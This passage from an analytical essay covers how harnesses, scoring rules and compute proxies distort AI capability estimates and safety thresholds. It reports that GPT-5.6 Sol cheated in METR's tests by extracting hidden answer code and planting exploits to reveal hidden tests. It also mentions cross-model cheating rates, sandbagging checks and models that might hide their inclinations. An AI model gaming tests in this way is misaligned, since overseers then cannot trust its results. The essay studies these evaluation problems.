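| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
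| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two published scores are the best for each harness, so they come from different effort settings. Astra scores 36 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and 80 points higher at low effort. Effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness but almost none in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

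99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do on these games under the definition of capability used here. Letting a model keep its own reasoning is a reasonable condition, and OpenAI's products work that way. The 62.7% measures Astra's narrower ability to play when it has to put everything it needs later into its notes.

ARC Prize still treats Astra's lower score, 62.7%, as the like-for-like figure, because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A gap between two models then can't come from memory tools that only one company built. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, which made Astra's score look nearly 13 times as high as Sol's instead of 8 times. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake.

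OpenAI would prefer comparisons that use the same settings as its products. It has an interest in higher scores, but its argument has some merit. It trains its models to rely on retained reasoning, so a harness that discards the reasoning may handicap them more than a rival's model trained to keep good notes. Identical conditions would then give the two companies' models different intercepts. Nobody can judge the size of this effect from OpenAI's models alone. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses, which should help once several companies' models have been tested on both.

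Which score an evaluator should use depends on her purpose. If her curve is based on older models in the Standard harness, 62.7% is the only score she can enter. If she wants to know what customers could do with Astra next week, she should use the setup they will have, which may include more than memory. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote maze solvers and programs that checked its predictions. ARC Prize regards those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

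### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

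The 50% time horizon depends on how METR marks those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules shows what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have been able to solve the task legitimately. Counting it as a success credits Sol with software engineering when it demonstrated skill at breaking tests, which is a worrying capability but not the one the score is meant to measure. Discarding the attempts assumes that Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long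 tasks.

The estimates differ so much because very few tasks are long enough to estimate the upper end of the curve precisely. When METR (2026) released the current collection in January, 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Only 5 of those 31 had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. The 71-hour and 270-hour figures therefore describe tasks longer than any Sol attempted.

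Rearranging the formula for the time horizon shows how sensitive the result can be. If a model succeeds on a share $p$ of tasks that take people $t$ hours, then

$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/k}$$

Suppose the horizon were estimated from five 16-hour tasks alone, with $k = 0.6$, roughly the steepness that METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that solved two of the five would have a horizon of about 8 hours, and one that solved four would have a horizon of about 161 hours. METR fits the curve to all the tasks together, so two tasks would not move the estimate this far, but a few tasks still have a large influence on it.

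The result for Opus 4.6 is fragile in the same way, although the model raised no comparable problem with cheating. The model's estimated horizon in March was 12 hours, or 7 hours 11 minutes when METR (2026) left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects how much a handful of tasks can matter. Changing the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes *lowered* its horizon to 9 hours, because without those failures the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

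The scoring rule also affects some models much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, in which the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. CheatBench uses different tasks from METR's, and instructions such as "do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating. Even so, with a spread that wide, no single correction would make horizons comparable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 at 11.3 hours, but only if Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated.

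Trends across many models seem more robust than the horizons of individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error could change a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the scale itself may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

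METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but longer tasks don't remove disputes about scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful, a judgement no program could have made. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state in the title of this update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

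### Training compute as a legal proxy

If a law had used time horizons, regulators would have had to choose among three values for Sol. The EU AI Act uses training compute instead. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet extra duties to assess and reduce the risk.

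Under Article 52, a developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can accept or reject the argument, and it can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Compute therefore determines which developers have to make the argument, but they must support it with other evidence, such as benchmark scores.

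California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, as having substantially identical text. Both laws require developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but neither sets a minimum standard for the plan.

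Compute has advantages as a legal proxy for capability. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so the law can apply before there is a model to test. The figure doesn't depend on prompts, harnesses or scoring rules, and a model can't lower it by underperforming. Compute is also harder to game than a benchmark, because cutting it normally means giving up some capability.

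The last advantage weakened when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably broke the pattern in which each GPT model used more training compute than the one before. Most developers had used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From around September 2024, new post-training methods let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million.

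The same saving could take a model under a legal threshold. Suppose a developer once needed $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to reach some level of ability. The total in the illustration falls from 202 to 22, so the developer would now need

$$3 \times 10^{25} \times \frac{22}{202} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

and the presumption would no longer apply, even though the model could do the same things. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

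It also predicted that the dip in total compute would be temporary. Once developers had scaled up the later training, they would have to increase total compute again, and GPT-6 would probably need more than GPT-4.5. On this view, more compute still increases ability, but the change in training method sharply raised the ability gained per unit of compute, so a fixed compute threshold no longer marks the same level of ability.

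The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Epoch AI finds that open models small enough to run on a personal computer match frontier abilities in under a year, which suggests that a dangerous ability first seen in models above a threshold could soon appear in models below it.

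As Epoch AI notes, it is also unclear whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used for a larger model that wrote its training data. A recital to the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data but does not mention the training of the model that generated it. A change of harness like Astra's would not change training compute under any definition.

Compute can still help in deciding whom to question first. An error at that stage means some extra paperwork or a missed test, and the Commission can correct some of the misses by designating smaller models. But a compute figure below the threshold is very weak evidence that a particular model lacks an ability.

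### From test results to "cannot do"

Developers' own thresholds concern abilities, but they too rely mostly on proxies, largely because direct tests take too long to run on every variant. Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before release, often in short-lived variants. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for deliberate underperformance during a 24-hour review before internal use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and the biology trial gave its participants eight weeks in the laboratory.

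To conclude from a score that a model *cannot* do something, an evaluator has to turn a lower bound into an upper one. In simplified form she needs

$$s + m < T$$

where $s$ is the best score anyone has obtained, $m$ is an allowance for what better elicitation could add, and $T$ is the score at which she would start to expect the dangerous ability. Both $m$ and $T$ come from experience with earlier models. If $T$ had been 70% on a test that behaved like ARC-AGI-3, Astra's 62.7% would have looked safe to anyone who allowed less than 7 points for the harness. The actual difference was 37.

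METR has stated this dependence on earlier models unusually clearly. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes) and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement, citing both the on-trend horizon and the absence of "risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". The second reason is in effect a condition for the old calibration to still apply, and an outside reader can't check it without knowing the architecture.

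The argument had less support for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR didn't trust any of its three horizon estimates for the model. METR instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That threshold is high, so the conclusion may well hold even if the scores contain large errors. But a trend describes typical new models, and an unusual one could depart from it. METR also notes that OpenAI had the right to review the post, though METR didn't change its conclusions as a result.

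Requiring safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability reverses the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. It applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had for earlier models. Under this rule, a poor test leads to more caution, whereas a developer that waits for proof of danger can treat a poor test as reassurance.

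An estimate may not settle whether a company's models have crossed a threshold, as a dispute over Anthropic's research threshold shows. The threshold is the point where Anthropic's models speed up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models hadn't reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who interprets the evidence as meaning that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

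Both claims could be true, since they are about two months apart, but the range includes values above and below 2. METR also attributes only about 80% of the speed-up to AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Much of the evidence for faster research is itself a composite of benchmark scores. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR's earlier trial with software developers gives good reason to distrust such reports.

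Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what models do on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, a company that set its safeguards by those extrapolations would restrict some models earlier than it needed to. Overestimating capability is less dangerous than underestimating it, but it is expensive and gives companies a reason to loosen the threshold.

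Delaney and colleagues classify a "cannot do" claim as an argument from *means*, and expect such arguments to weaken fastest as models improve. Developers can instead argue from *opportunity* (access controls and monitoring would stop the harm) or from *motive* (the model isn't inclined to cause it). The major frameworks already cover more than means. Google DeepMind's describes safeguards for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. Anthropic's has a threshold for opportunities for serious sabotage, and OpenAI's calls for safeguards that withstand both malicious people and misaligned models. These arguments need their own tests, and a model that hides its inclinations could defeat the tests of motive.

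### Changes that trigger a new evaluation

The first versions of these frameworks tied new tests to increases in compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after each fourfold increase in "effective" compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after each sixfold increase. Both added a three-month time limit to catch progress from fine-tuning and similar improvements, since a compute threshold alone would not have triggered new tests when only the harness changed.

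Delaney and colleagues propose that developers ask three questions about models in internal use. The first is whether the model poses more risk than any the developer has released to the public. It does if it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a novel way that makes misalignment harder to rule out, such as training that produces a model that reasons in numerical states instead of human language. The second is whether the change has undermined the previous safety argument, in which case the developer must provide an updated one within 14 days. The third is whether three months have passed since the last report.

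The rule about novel training is valuable because it applies even when test scores stay the same. A company that moved to latent reasoning would have to make its case again because the old evidence came from a different kind of system. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to report how much of a model's reasoning people can read and whether training has made it harder to monitor. Astra's reduced monitorability would belong in such a report, whatever the cause.

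The rule about capability is harder to apply. Adding one tool, fixing a bug or rewording a system prompt doesn't by itself call for a new report, which is sensible when a company makes such changes every day. But changing two settings tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and that change might have looked as minor as the others. The developer would have to run a test to learn whether the change was big enough to require testing. The lighter treatment of "similarly safe or safer models" in the EU's Code of Practice raises a similar difficulty, since two models with the same scores may not be similar.

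A developer can run a quick test after every change and repeat the longer tests when its result shifts. This would have caught the change in Sol but missed the damage to the 3-bit copy of Qwen3-30B, which showed in tool use and not on reasoning benchmarks. The quarterly report is therefore a useful backstop, particularly for small changes that add up, provided that the developer repeats some of the longer tests for it. Delaney and colleagues allow a developer to cite recent results that "remain valid" instead of repeating tests, so somebody still has to judge whether the old results apply to the changed system. They also ask for a technical annex with the prompts, harness and scoring criteria, which would at least let a regulator see which of Astra's two scores, or Sol's three, a company had used.
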